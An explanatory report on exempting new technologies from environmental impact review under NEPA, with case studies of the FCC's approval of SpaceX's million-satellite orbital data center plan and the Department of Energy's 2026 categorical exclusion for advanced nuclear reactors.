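# Exempting new technologies from impact review when evidence is lacking

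## What it means to exempt a technology from review

Many laws require an impact review, which is a study of the likely harms of an activity or product before it goes ahead. Regulators often exempt a whole class of activities because they judge the effects normally insignificant. For a familiar class, such as routine road repairs, they can base that judgment on decades of cases. A new technology offers few cases or none, so they have to rely on a prototype, an older product that looks similar, a number, or sometimes just an argument.

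SpaceX's plan for data centers in orbit is a current American example. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that satellites use, for permission to launch and operate up to one million satellites. The FCC (2026) gave the public until March 6 to comment. About 15,000 active satellites now orbit Earth, up from some 1,400 in 2015, according to *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, a statement from the environmental law group Earthjustice. Nobody has operated a constellation close to the proposed size, so nobody has measured how its worn-out satellites would affect the upper atmosphere as they fall back through it.

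Since 1986 the FCC had exempted all its actions from environmental study except those that met certain conditions, and its officials were applying that exemption to large constellations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Satellite Licensing* (2022) that the FCC had never reviewed whether the exemption should cover large constellations. Instead of relying on that exemption, the FCC voted on September 30, 2026 to roll back its environmental review requirements, according to Neenan's *FCC Rolls Back Environmental Reviews to Speed Wireless Deployments* (2026). In *Letter to Chairman Carr in Support of FCC Report and Order* (2026), Neal of the US Chamber of Commerce agreed with the FCC that operations in space fall outside the environmental statute. On November 25 the FCC approved the million satellites and dismissed the environmental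 objections as outside its authority, according to NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

### Three levels of review, and their equivalents elsewhere

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major actions, including many of the licenses they grant, before deciding whether to proceed. It does not require them to choose the least environmentally harmful option.

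The depth of review depends on the effects the agency expects. If an action has reasonably foreseeable significant effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement (EIS), the full study. If the foreseeable effects are not significant, or the effects are unknown, it writes a shorter environmental assessment (EA). An EA ends either in a finding of no significant impact (FONSI) or in a decision to go on to an EIS. The lightest level is the categorical exclusion. An agency can list classes of actions that it has determined normally have no significant environmental effect, and actions in those classes need neither an EA nor an EIS.

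According to a footnote in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a project with unknown effects gets an environmental assessment unless a categorical exclusion applies. An agency that applies an exclusion to a technology nobody has yet operated at scale is therefore overriding this default and claiming to know enough about the technology's effects to skip the assessment.

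Exclusions are also the usual way of complying with NEPA. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees the statute, has estimated that they make up over 95% of all NEPA analyses, according to the Congressional Research Service. The council's chairman, Scarlett, counted more than 2,000 exclusions at over 80 agencies in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026).

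Scarlett also described an exclusion as a form of review, and lawyers who work with NEPA tend to resist calling it an "exemption." Their objection is reasonable, because an official still has to check that the exclusion fits the project. But nobody writes a study of the project's effects, and that study is what matters to someone worried about them.

Other areas of law reach the same result in different ways. A court or regulator may make a de minimis finding, which is a decision that an effect or risk is too small for the law to address. Lawmakers may also sort products into risk tiers, usually based on what the products are for, and apply the heavier duties only to the upper tiers. Under the EU AI Act, for example, most of the safety and documentation duties apply to systems in listed uses or regulated products. In both approaches, someone has decided that the individual case doesn't need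 a closer look.

### Trivial effects and impracticable reviews

Regulators grant exemptions from review on two different grounds, which people arguing about exemptions easily confuse. The first is that the effect is trivial, so a study would find nothing worth knowing. The second is that reviewing everything is impractical. Some of the studies might well find something, but the agency lacks the staff to do them all, or the harm from delay would outweigh the value of the findings.

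Impracticability is a serious argument. According to the Congressional Research Service, CEQ's stated purpose for exclusions is to cut delay and paperwork so that agencies can concentrate on actions with more potential for harm. Given the 95% figure, agencies would have to produce some twenty times as many studies if they wrote at least an EA for everything they now exclude, and with the same staff most of those studies would be thin. The fact sheet for the FCC's draft order, *Modernizing the Commission’s National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), gives an industry projection of more than $2 billion in permitting costs over ten years under the old rules. That projection comes from the companies that would pay, and it covers communications infrastructure generally, but the burden it describes is real.

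The burden of review is not evidence about harm, though. An agency can be short of staff whether or not the satellites are damaging the ozone layer. If burden is the problem, a less burdensome review solves it as well as no review does. Earthjustice's *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) asked for one study covering all the proposed orbital data centers, after which individual applications could move faster. This would partly address a complaint about workload, but someone who thinks the effects are trivial would still consider the study unnecessary.

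SpaceX's reply to its critics in March shows how the two grounds mix. Its main argument was legal, that NEPA does not apply to satellites in space. But SpaceX (2026) also argued from impracticability, complaining of attempts to "monopolize Commission resources", and it promised to deploy the satellites in phases so that it could monitor their actual effects on the atmosphere and check its models against real data. The monitoring plan is sensible, but it conflicts with any claim that the effects are already known to be trivial, because its purpose is to find out what they are.

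Some exemptions rest on neither ground. Congress can write an exclusion into a statute without finding that the activity is normally harmless, perhaps because it wants roads or emergency repairs to go faster. The Congressional Research Service notes that such an exclusion may stay in force even if significant effects appear. The FCC's September order is similar, because a ruling that NEPA does not apply to space requires no finding about the stratosphere. Such exemptions are not evidence of safety, because nobody decided that the activities were safe.

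### What an official claims by exempting a project

An official who exempts a project because its effects are trivial implicitly claims that the class of activity is normally harmless, that the project belongs to that class, and that nothing about the project is unusual enough to make it an exception. Federal energy officials address these claims in roughly this order under the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026). They first check whether a proposed reactor meets the conditions that define the class. If it does, they look for extraordinary circumstances, meaning features of the case that may make the effects of a normally excluded action significant.

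Calling a class of projects normally harmless is a claim about how often they cause harm. Scarlett reads "normally" as "considerably more often than not", which leaves room for a minority of harmful projects inside an exempt class. An agency needs past cases to estimate how often harm occurs, and for a new technology it has to take them from smaller versions or older products. In the reactor notice, the Department of Energy acknowledges that past advanced reactor projects served only for experiments, testing and demonstration. Extending their record to commercial power plants is a prediction, which may be a good one but needs its own support.

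For familiar activities, reading the rule is mostly enough to tell whether a project belongs to the exempt class. A new technology can fit the wording of the class even when the reasons for the exemption don't apply to it. The FCC's 1986 exclusion exempted everything outside a few conditions, which mostly concerned the Earth's surface, such as whether a company would build in a wildlife preserve. A class defined by its exceptions includes whatever engineers invent later, so under the wording a license for one satellite and a license for a million are the same kind of thing, though their effects on the upper atmosphere may have very little in common. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and other groups, which replied to SpaceX in PEER (2026), had this in mind when they told the FCC that its exclusion was overly broad.

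To check for anything unusual, officials need to know what is usual and which features to look for. GAO found that the FCC had not identified or published the factors it would consider. For a first-of-a-kind technology, the check can be too strict or too lax. If novelty itself counts as unusual, no new technology qualifies for the exemption. If officials use a checklist of old hazards, a technology with new hazards passes. For example, checking for construction in a wildlife preserve would not flag a satellite.

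With a familiar technology, the three claims support each other. An agency can tolerate a loosely defined class if its staff know what a bad case looks like. Lack of experience weakens all three claims at once, so a regulator who is unsure whether the class is harmless cannot rely much on the later checks.

GAO had asked the FCC to review whether licensing large constellations normally has no significant effect, to set up a periodic review of the exclusion, and to publish its factors for identifying extraordinary circumstances. The FCC agreed to all three recommendations in 2022, but they were still open in summer 2026. Under the September order, the agency can license constellations without first determining whether doing so normally has no significant effect.

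### Missed harms and wasted reviews

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. Exempting a technology that turns out to be harmful is a false negative, like a medical test that misses a disease. Reviewing one that turns out to be harmless is a false positive, or false alarm.

Opponents of exemptions mostly fear harm that nobody is looking for. In the orbital case, Earthjustice named damage to the ozone layer, changes in stratospheric chemistry and a degraded night sky. If no one measures these things beforehand, it will be hard to show later that the satellites changed them, so a false negative may never be discovered. Supporters fear that review will delay useful technology needlessly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, welcomed the FCC's vote for this reason, saying that opponents had used NEPA as a litigation tool until companies gave up on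 their projects. These losses can also be hard to see, because nobody can identify the network a company never built or the customers who went without it.

The trade-off fits in one line. Let $p$ be the share of projects in a class that would do serious harm, $d$ the chance that a review finds the harm and someone acts on it, $H$ the size of the harm, and $c$ the cost of one review, delay included. Reviewing the class is worthwhile if

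$$p \cdot d \cdot H > c.$$

Suppose a review costs $200,000, one project in a thousand is harmful, and review averts half of the harm. Review then breaks even if a harmful project does $400 million of damage. The regulator should exempt the class if the damage would be $50 million and review every project in it if the damage would be $1 billion. For an old technology, the probability of harm $p$ and its size $H$ come from records. For a new one, the regulator can usually estimate the cost of review $c$ fairly well but can do little more than guess at the other values. This gives those who object to the cost of review an advantage unrelated to the merits of their case.

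Guesses about scale matter as much as guesses about harm. According to NPR, the astrophysicist Adam Becker told reporters that the million satellites were a fantasy and would not happen. If Becker is right, a full study of their effects would have been a kind of false positive, because it would have examined something that never existed. The license does not rule this out, since it requires SpaceX to deploy only one satellite by November 2033. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the first 10% must be deployed by November 2035. That is 100,000 satellites, more than six times the number now active.

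### The rules that remain

A technology exempted from impact review must still meet other safety rules. SpaceX still needed its FCC license, and Neal stressed that the FCC's requirements on radio-frequency exposure, antenna registration and orbital debris stay in place. The Federal Aviation Administration separately licenses launches. Under the Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors Written Record of Support* (2026), a reactor developer whose project skips the NEPA study must still meet federal nuclear safety requirements, including a documented safety analysis.

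Where such rules are strict and cover the main hazards, a separate impact review may add little except delay, which is one of the better arguments for an exemption. But safety rules cover only harms that someone has already thought of, while impact review is more open-ended. The American Astronomical Society's complaint about the orbital data centers concerns a harm that safety rules don't cover. Astronomers want the FCC to weigh the damage to their observations because, as Smith quotes the society, no other licensing agency can. The FCC replied that the matter was outside its jurisdiction.

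Exemptions for new technologies take a few forms, and regulators often combine them. In some, the developer is the first to decide whether the exemption applies, an arrangement known as self-classification.

| Ground for the exemption | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Past reviews | The agency | Earlier studies of similar projects that found no significant effect |
| Clean record | The agency or lawmakers | Years of use without recorded harm |
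| A number, such as a dose, a volume or an amount of computing | Regulators or lawmakers set the number; the developer often does the measuring | A measurement or estimate for the product, and the reasoning behind the number |
| Resemblance to an older product | Often the developer first, with or without a check by the regulator | A comparison with a product already in use |
| Listed use | Lawmakers write the list; the developer usually classifies its own product | The product's intended purpose |

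## How a US agency justifies a categorical exclusion

An agency that wants to add a class of actions to its list of categorical exclusions follows the procedure in Scarlett's April 9, 2026 memorandum to federal agencies. The memorandum has no legal force. It replaced the Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies on Establishing, Applying, and Revising* (2010), which also had no legal force but explained binding regulations. CEQ withdrew those regulations in April 2025.

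The agency first writes a substantiation record, which sets out the data and reasoning behind its determination that the class of actions normally has no significant effect. The record can be brief if the effects are inherently negligible, and should be fuller if the actions are harmless only with safeguards built in. The agency then consults CEQ, typically for 30 days. Finally, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, telling people where to read the record.

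NEPA does not require the agency to ask for public comments, according to Scarlett, although other laws may. Under the old regulations, an agency had to publish a draft, consider the comments and obtain a written statement from CEQ that the exclusion conformed to NEPA. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* that skipping comments may expose both the agency and the companies relying on the exclusion to lawsuits. The Department of Energy chose to invite comments on its exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors, but only after the exclusion was in place, according to its *Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors (February 2026)*.

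Dropping the comment period for a familiar activity probably loses little, because the agency's own staff have seen many cases. With a new technology, the people who best understand the hazards may work outside the agency, and a comment period lets them correct the record before anyone relies on it.

### What "normally" requires

Scarlett's memorandum reads "normally" as "considerably more often than not" but gives no percentage. If it is enough for three projects in four to be harmless, officials would have to identify the harmful quarter case by case. The standard also doesn't account for severity, so a class of projects could meet it even if 99 in 100 did no damage and the other one poisoned a river.

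The old regulations were stricter about cumulative effects. They defined an exclusion as a class of actions that do not "individually or cumulatively" have a significant effect. The definition Congress added to NEPA in 2023 covers actions that "normally" have no significant effect and leaves out "cumulatively". Scarlett does not discuss cumulative effects. In 2010, CEQ advised agencies to consider how often they would use an exclusion, and in some cases to track its use, in case many small effects added up to a large one. For technologies that companies hope to deploy in large numbers, such as satellites, their combined effect is the main concern.

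### The accepted kinds of evidence

An agency usually justifies a categorical exclusion with earlier environmental assessments that it or another agency has written for similar projects. If those assessments consistently ended in findings of no significant impact, the agency can infer that the next one would too. If the findings depended on a precaution, the exclusion should require it. For example, if officials found no significant impact because the builder agreed to work only at a certain time of year, the exclusion should cover only work at that time of year.

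But a FONSI is a forecast, written before the project goes ahead. Twenty FONSIs are twenty predictions of no significant effect, and officials may have made the same mistake in each. In 2010 the Council on Environmental Quality therefore told agencies not to rely on FONSIs unless monitoring or other evidence had confirmed the predictions. According to Scarlett, agencies may consider what happened after projects went ahead, "if available", but they have no duty to collect new information, because Congress imposed none.

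For a technology with no operating history, any existing environmental assessments (EAs) will concern prototypes or pilot plants. These EAs can be good evidence about local effects, such as those of clearing land for a building, which are much the same whatever the building houses, but they are poor evidence about effects that grow with the number or size of installations. Unconfirmed forecasts about prototypes are even weaker evidence.

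An agency can also cite an environmental impact statement (EIS), although agencies write these when they expect significant effects, and Scarlett asks them to explain why the EIS is relevant. The 2010 guidance described a relevant case, in which an EIS for a large plan examines one self-contained activity within the plan and finds its effects insignificant. The agency could then exclude that activity elsewhere, once evidence from actual projects had confirmed the finding. For a new technology, an EIS may be the best written evidence available, since its preparers have had the time and budget to look for unfamiliar hazards. The single study of orbital data centers that Earthjustice requested could have served this purpose by identifying which kinds of project needed no further study, though its findings would still have been forecasts.

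Another agency's exclusion for similar actions also counts as evidence. The agency citing it should explain why the actions are similar, and either copy the original limits or explain why they are unnecessary. In 2010 CEQ asked for a closer comparison, including how and how often each agency carries out the actions, under what operating procedures and in what surroundings. This kind of evidence works well for office buildings or power lines, but it adds no observations about a new technology. If the first agency had no operating experience to draw on, a second agency that cites its exclusion has none either, even though the two appear to agree.

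That leaves expert judgment and published research, which are available from the start. An engineer can estimate a machine's noise, heat and emissions from its design before anyone builds it, and if the physics is well understood, the estimate may be better than a few old EAs. The estimate is less reliable when the harm depends on something nobody has thought to model. Scarlett asks agencies to describe the experts' experience and methods. The 2010 guidance went a little further and called for their credentials and an account of how they reached their conclusions.

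An agency may combine these kinds of evidence, but Scarlett asks it to explain whether any one of them would be sufficient alone or whether the case depends on all of them together. This requirement is useful for new technologies, because a record can look extensive even when all of it is based on the same few prototypes.

### Getting experience before granting the exclusion

Under the 2010 guidance, an agency with no experience of an activity could run an "impact demonstration project", in which it carried out the activity, with its own NEPA study, and monitored the actual effects during and afterward. The project had to represent the whole class of activities in its scope, operation and surroundings. An agency that wanted to use the exclusion in regions with different environments might need several projects. Scarlett does not mention demonstration projects. Agencies can still run them,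 but the current guidance gives them no particular reason to.

Demonstrations are slow and can't answer every question. One satellite burning up in the atmosphere reveals little about the effect of thousands doing so every year, and a two-year trial will miss damage that takes ten years to appear. Demonstrations would be most useful for technologies whose effects are local and appear quickly, such as a new type of battery installation. For these, monitoring a few projects would let an agency measure the effects at modest cost instead of guessing.

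The older guidance also recommended that agencies review every exclusion at least every seven years, partly because technology can change while an exclusion's wording stays the same. The Council on Environmental Quality gave the example of offshore drilling. Officials had used exclusions dating from before deepwater drilling was widespread to approve the well that blew out in the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster.

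Scarlett sets no review period for exclusions. Agencies may revise an exclusion "from time to time", and Scarlett's examples of reasons include clearing up ambiguity, widening the scope and removing a numerical limit. The examples for abolishing one are that the agency no longer uses it, has lost authority over the activity, or has concluded that NEPA does not apply. An agency could also withdraw an exclusion because the projects turned out to be harmful, but Scarlett does not give that as an example.

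The importance of this change is easy to overstate. The seven-year review was only a recommendation, and an exclusion stayed valid if the agency missed the date. The guidance did not prompt the FCC to review its satellite exclusion. Demonstration projects were also optional. The practical losses are the required comment period, which had legal force, and the rule that someone must check a FONSI against events before relying on it.

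### Borrowing another agency's exclusion

Section 109 of NEPA, which Congress added in 2023, lets an agency adopt another agency's categorical exclusion. In 2010, CEQ required an agency to establish its own exclusion, though it could use another agency's experience and records as evidence.

To adopt another agency's exclusion, an agency identifies one that covers its proposed actions, consults the agency that wrote it about whether the use is appropriate, tells the public which exclusion it plans to use, and documents the adoption. The steps do not include a new substantiation record. Scarlett adds that the agency need not consult CEQ, and cautions against requiring public comment because Congress meant to encourage adoption. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) reports that agencies have adopted 195 exclusions since January 2025.

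An agency has a strong case for adopting another agency's exclusion when the activity is the same. A power line has much the same effects whichever department approves it, and a second study would waste money. The risk is that agencies may adopt an exclusion before there is much experience with the activity. The Army adopted the reactor exclusion on September 1, 2026, when the exclusion was seven months old, according to the Department of Energy's *Department of the Army Notice of Adoption of DOE CX B5.26* (2026).

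If the agency that wrote an exclusion later narrows or withdraws it, Scarlett also allows agencies that adopted it to keep using the old wording "as long as the rationale supporting the categorical exclusion remains valid." This makes sense if the first agency has merely stopped doing that kind of work. If it withdrew the exclusion because projects were causing harm, the rationale would presumably no longer be valid, but each adopting agency decides that for itself, and Scarlett does not ask the first agency to warn the others.

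### Extraordinary circumstances

Before applying an exclusion to a project, officials check for extraordinary circumstances. Traditional examples are a protected species or a historic building at the site. Unless the agency's own procedures are stricter, officials who find such a circumstance can still use the exclusion if they conclude that a significant adverse effect is unlikely, or if they change the project to avoid one, for instance by moving the work away from a nesting area. They should then briefly record their reasons. If they cannot use the exclusion, they go on to an environmental assessment or an environmental impact statement.

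Most of this is older than the 2026 memorandum. CEQ had already agreed in 2010 that the need for further study should depend on the likely impact, not the mere presence of something like a historic building. The option of changing the project is newer. Greenberg Traurig compare it with the long-standing practice of issuing a FONSI on condition that the developer takes certain precautions. It works if officials know which change would prevent the harm, but with a new technology they often won't know.

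The 2010 guidance also offered advice that suits new technologies. An agency that needs a long list of extraordinary circumstances to keep an exclusion safe should ask whether the exclusion is appropriate at all.

### Splitting a project into small parts

Segmentation means dividing a project so that each part looks too small to matter. For example, a developer might present a fifty-mile road as ten five-mile roads, each short enough for an exclusion. CEQ tried to prevent this in 2010 by telling agencies that an exclusion must cover the entire action. It said they should not use one for a part that depends on the rest, and that each excluded action had to be useful by itself.

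Scarlett's memorandum lets agencies cover a single action with several exclusions, which CEQ used to discourage because of concerns about segmentation, according to Greenberg Traurig. The agency must still make one determination for the whole action, and the exclusions together must support the conclusion that the project "considered in its entirety" is unlikely to have a significant adverse effect. An official who takes this requirement seriously would not exclude the fifty-mile road.

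Each exclusion has a substantiation record for its own class of actions. An official who combines four exclusions has four records, but none covers the combination. This hardly matters for a familiar combination, such as a building and its access road. For a large installation of a new kind, however, there may be no studies of the effects of the whole.

### How much of NEPA practice consists of exclusions

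CEQ's estimate that 95% of NEPA analyses are categorical exclusions goes back at least to GAO's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), which also puts environmental assessments at less than 5% and environmental impact statements at less than 1%. CEQ had to estimate these shares because agencies did not routinely track how many assessments or exclusions they completed. GAO also found little information on what reviews cost, and the only government-wide figure, from 2003, put a typical impact statement at $250,000 to $2 million.

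Better data now exist for energy projects. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, a study for the nonprofit Clean Air Task Force, Zapatka and Landau (2026) analyzed about 32,000 energy-related reviews, most since 2000, and found that 91% were exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land. Records of EAs and exclusions are incomplete for other agencies, so the old 95% estimate for the whole government remains untested, though it looks about right.

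These numbers can mislead because many exclusions cover office tasks or research grants that nobody would want to study, while a few large projects can account for much of the environmental damage. Zapatka and Landau also point out that a count of exclusions does not measure how well officials made the decisions. Nor does it show how many excluded projects went on to have significant effects, which one would need to know to test the claim that a class is normally harmless.

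The time an exclusion saves depends on the review the agency would otherwise have done. According to Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026), an exclusion can cut permitting from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases. Several years is realistic for an environmental impact statement (EIS). The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for those completed in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. The median for 2019 through 2024 was 2.8 years. Agencies completed 41% of the 2024 statements within two years, now the statutory deadline.

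But without the exclusion, a project that belongs in an exempt class would normally need only an EA. CEQ cites an average of 9.6 months for EAs that the Department of Transportation both began and finished between 2021 and 2023. That selection leaves out the slowest cases, so the true average is probably higher. Even so, an exclusion likely saves months rather than years in most cases, though that may still matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors.

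### Exclusions for AI data centers

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It concerns AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that support them. A project qualifies if, for example, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.

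The order gave agencies ten days to identify existing exclusions that could help build such projects. It also told CEQ to coordinate new exclusions for related actions that normally have no significant effect. Agencies were to "rely on any sufficient basis", as each agency determines, to establish these exclusions. An agency must therefore still find that a class of actions normally has no significant effect, but it has wide discretion over the evidence for that finding.

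Another clause keeps some projects out of NEPA altogether. If federal loans, grants or tax incentives cover less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume that the money does not give them enough control to trigger a review. That presumption would cover a $1 billion data center with $490 million of federal support. NEPA applies to a data center only if the project needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money, as lawyers at the firm Hunton explain in Power Magazine's *Permitting the AI Boom*. It may therefore not apply to a privately financed data center on private land.

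Since the order, agencies have adopted several exclusions that could cover parts of a data center project. FedCenter's *Notice of Adoption of Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2026) reports that the Air Force announced on February 24, 2026, that it was adopting 27 exclusions from seven agencies. The Department of Energy's *Department of the Air Force Notice of Adoption of Multiple DOE CXs* (2026) lists the 16 that came from that department, including ones for building power lines, substations, solar panels and battery storage. These exclusions and the reactor exclusion that the Army adopted cover much of the equipment that supplies a data center with electricity, though the Air Force list does not mention data centers.

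An exclusion that the Department of Energy adopted from the Coast Guard on July 13, 2026, comes closer to covering the building itself. It applies to new construction on four conditions, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Adoption of U.S. Coast Guard CX L14 (July 13, 2026)* (2026):

- The structure and its use substantially comply with local planning and zoning standards.
- The site is heavily developed, or someone has already disturbed the land and it lies in a developed area.
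- The use will not substantially increase the number of vehicles at the facility.
- The site and scale of construction are consistent with nearby buildings.

The Department of Energy (2026) plans to use it for construction on previously disturbed land next to power plants or other industrial facilities.

Because these exclusions were adopted under section 109, the evidence for them is whatever the original agencies compiled for their own purposes. For power lines and substations, that evidence is long experience with equipment that works the same way whoever uses the electricity. The Coast Guard's conditions fit data centers less well. They are sensible tests for an ordinary building, which mainly affects the land it occupies and the traffic it attracts. A large data center might pass all four, since it can stand among industrial buildings of similar size and employ few people. None of the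 conditions limits electricity or water use, so an official worried about either would have to raise it as an extraordinary circumstance.

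## The 2026 exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors

On February 2, 2026, the Department of Energy added advanced nuclear reactors to its list of categorical exclusions as B5.26, effective the same day. The exclusion covers a reactor's authorization, siting, construction, operation and decommissioning, and a single project may include several reactors.

To use the exclusion, officials must make two findings set out in the Department of Energy's notice. One is that the project's fuel, design, operating plans and potential inventory of fission products (the radioactive atoms left over when uranium splits) "reduce sufficiently the risk of adverse offsite consequences" from a release. The other is that the developer can manage the project's hazardous waste, radioactive waste and spent fuel under applicable requirements. The project must also meet conditions common to many of the department's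 exclusions. For example, it must not require a major new waste facility or have the potential to significantly harm wetlands or endangered species.

Neither finding involves a number. B5.26 does not limit power, land area or the number of reactors, and the department did not define "advanced." In May 2025, President Trump had ordered the department to create exclusions "as appropriate for reactors within certain parameters." The department named the parameters but left officials to decide case by case what values are acceptable.

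### The eight reviews in the record

The substantiation record lists eight earlier NEPA reviews. Several concern reactors that use TRISO fuel, small uranium particles sealed in ceramic coatings.

| Reactor | Review | Design | Thermal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARVEL | EA, 2021 | Liquid-metal coolant | 0.1 megawatts |
| Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment | EA, 2023 | Fuel dissolved in molten salt | 0.2 megawatts |
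| Abilene Christian University | EA, 2024 | Fuel dissolved in molten salt | 1 megawatt |
| DOME test bed | EA, 2025 | Various designs with TRISO fuel | Up to 20 megawatts |
| Hermes 2 | EA, 2024 | TRISO fuel, molten salt coolant | 35 megawatts for each of two reactors |
| Project Pele | EIS, 2022 | TRISO fuel, gas coolant | Not listed (1 to 5 megawatts of electricity) |
| Versatile Test Reactor | EIS, 2022 | Sodium coolant | 300 megawatts |
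| TREAT | EA, 2014 | Existing test reactor, restarted | Short high-power tests |

All six EAs ended in findings of no significant impact, and the two impact statements also predicted small effects. But the Department of Energy cites operating experience for only one of the eight reactors, TREAT, a test reactor in Idaho that restarted in 2017 after being on standby. The department reports that the conclusions of its 2014 assessment "have held" since the restart. The other seven reviews are forecasts, including one for the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment, which is meant to be the first fast reactor with circulating fuel.

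The Department of Energy wrote the impact statement for the Versatile Test Reactor and helped the Department of Defense write the one for Project Pele. According to the record, both projects got full impact statements because their effects were uncertain, since the Department of Energy had never before evaluated the construction and operation of new reactors under NEPA. Its experience of reviewing new reactors, as opposed to running them, was therefore about five years old when it declared advanced reactors as a class normally harmless.

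### The department's case

The department has better arguments than this list of reviews, and the best is that an accident cannot release more radioactive material than the reactor contains. The fission product inventory therefore limits the harm, and engineers can calculate that inventory from the design before anyone builds the reactor. For a small enough reactor, this argument depends very little on an operating record.

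Estimated radiation doses can be far below regulatory limits. Officials estimated that the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment would give a member of the public 0.0024 millirem a year, about one four-thousandth of the 10-millirem regulatory limit. The actual dose could be a hundred times higher and still support a finding of no significant impact from normal operation.

The evidence on fuel is also strong. In tests, TRISO particles have withstood temperatures of up to 1,800°C, so the fuel should hold its radioactive contents even if normal cooling fails. The department also cites experiments on metal fuel at an earlier reactor and the use of a third type of fuel in university research reactors. This evidence covers fuel rather than complete power plants, but fuel is the component that matters most in an accident.

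Finally, the department's nuclear safety rules still apply. They require a documented safety analysis showing, among other things, that the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand would expose people off-site to no more than 25 rem. For new facilities, the department aims for 5 rem at the boundary. These rules reduce the chance of a disaster, but a reactor that complies with them can still have significant effects. Twenty-five rem is more than 200 years' worth of natural background radiation in central Utah, where the department has since approved a reactor under B5.26.

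Supporters also want to save time. *Nuclear Power* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says that an average impact statement takes nearly three years. But most of the new reactors in the record needed only an environmental assessment (EA).

### From test reactors to power plants

All eight reviews concerned reactors for research, testing or demonstration. The department also included commercial plants, reasoning that the "advanced fuel forms, inherently safe designs, and inventories of potential fission products" of these reactors indicate that reactors "developed for additional purposes, such as power production and industrial applications" belong in the class too.

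As far as the fuel is concerned, this is a fair inference, at least for plants that use the same fuel under similar conditions. It is much weaker for the inventory, which grows with the reactor. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), which supports advanced reactors and favors an exclusion for some of them, explained in its comments that the inventory depends on how much energy the reactor has produced:

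$$\text{inventory} \propto P \times t,$$

where $P$ is the thermal power and $t$ is the time in operation since the last refueling. (This is approximate. Short-lived products such as iodine-131 level off after a couple of months, so their amount depends mainly on power.) A larger inventory also gives off more heat after shutdown, and if the cooling system cannot remove that heat, the fuel may be damaged. A passive cooling system that is adequate for a small reactor may not be adequate for a large one.

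The five EAs covered new reactors with 0.1 to 35 megawatts of thermal power. TerraPower's Natrium reactor, whose development the department supports, would produce 840 megawatts, 24 times as much as the largest of those reactors. It would also run almost continuously, while the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment would run at full power for only 1,000 hours. In one year at full power, Natrium would produce about 37,000 times as much energy as the experiment would in those 1,000 hours.

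The Clean Air Task Force slightly overstates the gap. It says the largest reactor in the record is 35 megawatts, but the impact statement for the Versatile Test Reactor covered a 300-megawatt reactor and predicted generally small consequences. Still, that was a forecast for one design at either of two government laboratories, and Natrium would be almost three times as powerful.

The department writes that the significance of a reactor's effects depends mainly on local conditions. But four of the five new-reactor EAs concerned sites with a nuclear history, and the fifth concerned an existing university building. None assessed the effects of clearing undeveloped land for a large plant.

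It isn't clear how many power plants will use B5.26. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, licenses commercial reactors, while the Department of Energy mostly authorizes research and test reactors. The attorneys general of Washington, California and other states argued in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) that the department has no authority to extend the exclusion to power production. Natrium went through ordinary review, in which the NRC wrote an impact statement for its construction and the department supplemented it with an EA.

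### Deciding that a risk is "sufficiently" low

The Clean Air Task Force's main legal objection would apply even if every reactor were small. The statute refers to actions that an agency "has determined" are normally harmless, so the agency should make that determination before it creates the exclusion. Under B5.26, officials judge the risk later, one project at a time, even though deciding whether a particular project's effects are significant is the purpose of an EA. If officials find the risk low enough, they have reached an EA's central conclusion without writing one. Otherwise, the exclusion has saved them no work, and they have already done much of what an EA requires.

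The department could reply that officials always have to check whether a project belongs to an exempt class, and that for reactors they have an unusually detailed safety analysis to help them. But most of its other exclusions don't require officials to judge how much environmental harm is acceptable. One, for example, covers wind turbines generally less than 200 feet tall. Deciding whether a reactor's risk is "sufficiently" low does require that judgment, and B5.26 gives no benchmark for it.

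The Clean Air Task Force proposed two fixes, which the department could combine. The department could limit the exclusion to reactors of up to 35 megawatts and raise the limit as environmental assessments for larger ones end in findings of no significant impact. Or it could require developers to show that the worst credible accident would not force neighbors to shelter or evacuate, which typically means a dose below 1 to 5 rem. The dose test would still require an analysis of each project, so the group's own objection partly applies to it, but outsiders could compare the result with a numerical limit.

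A power limit would also have restricted the industry less than one might expect. The Clean Air Task Force lists designs from nine companies in the department's Reactor Pilot Program, which is meant to get new reactors running quickly under the department's own authority. Five of the nine are below 35 megawatts.

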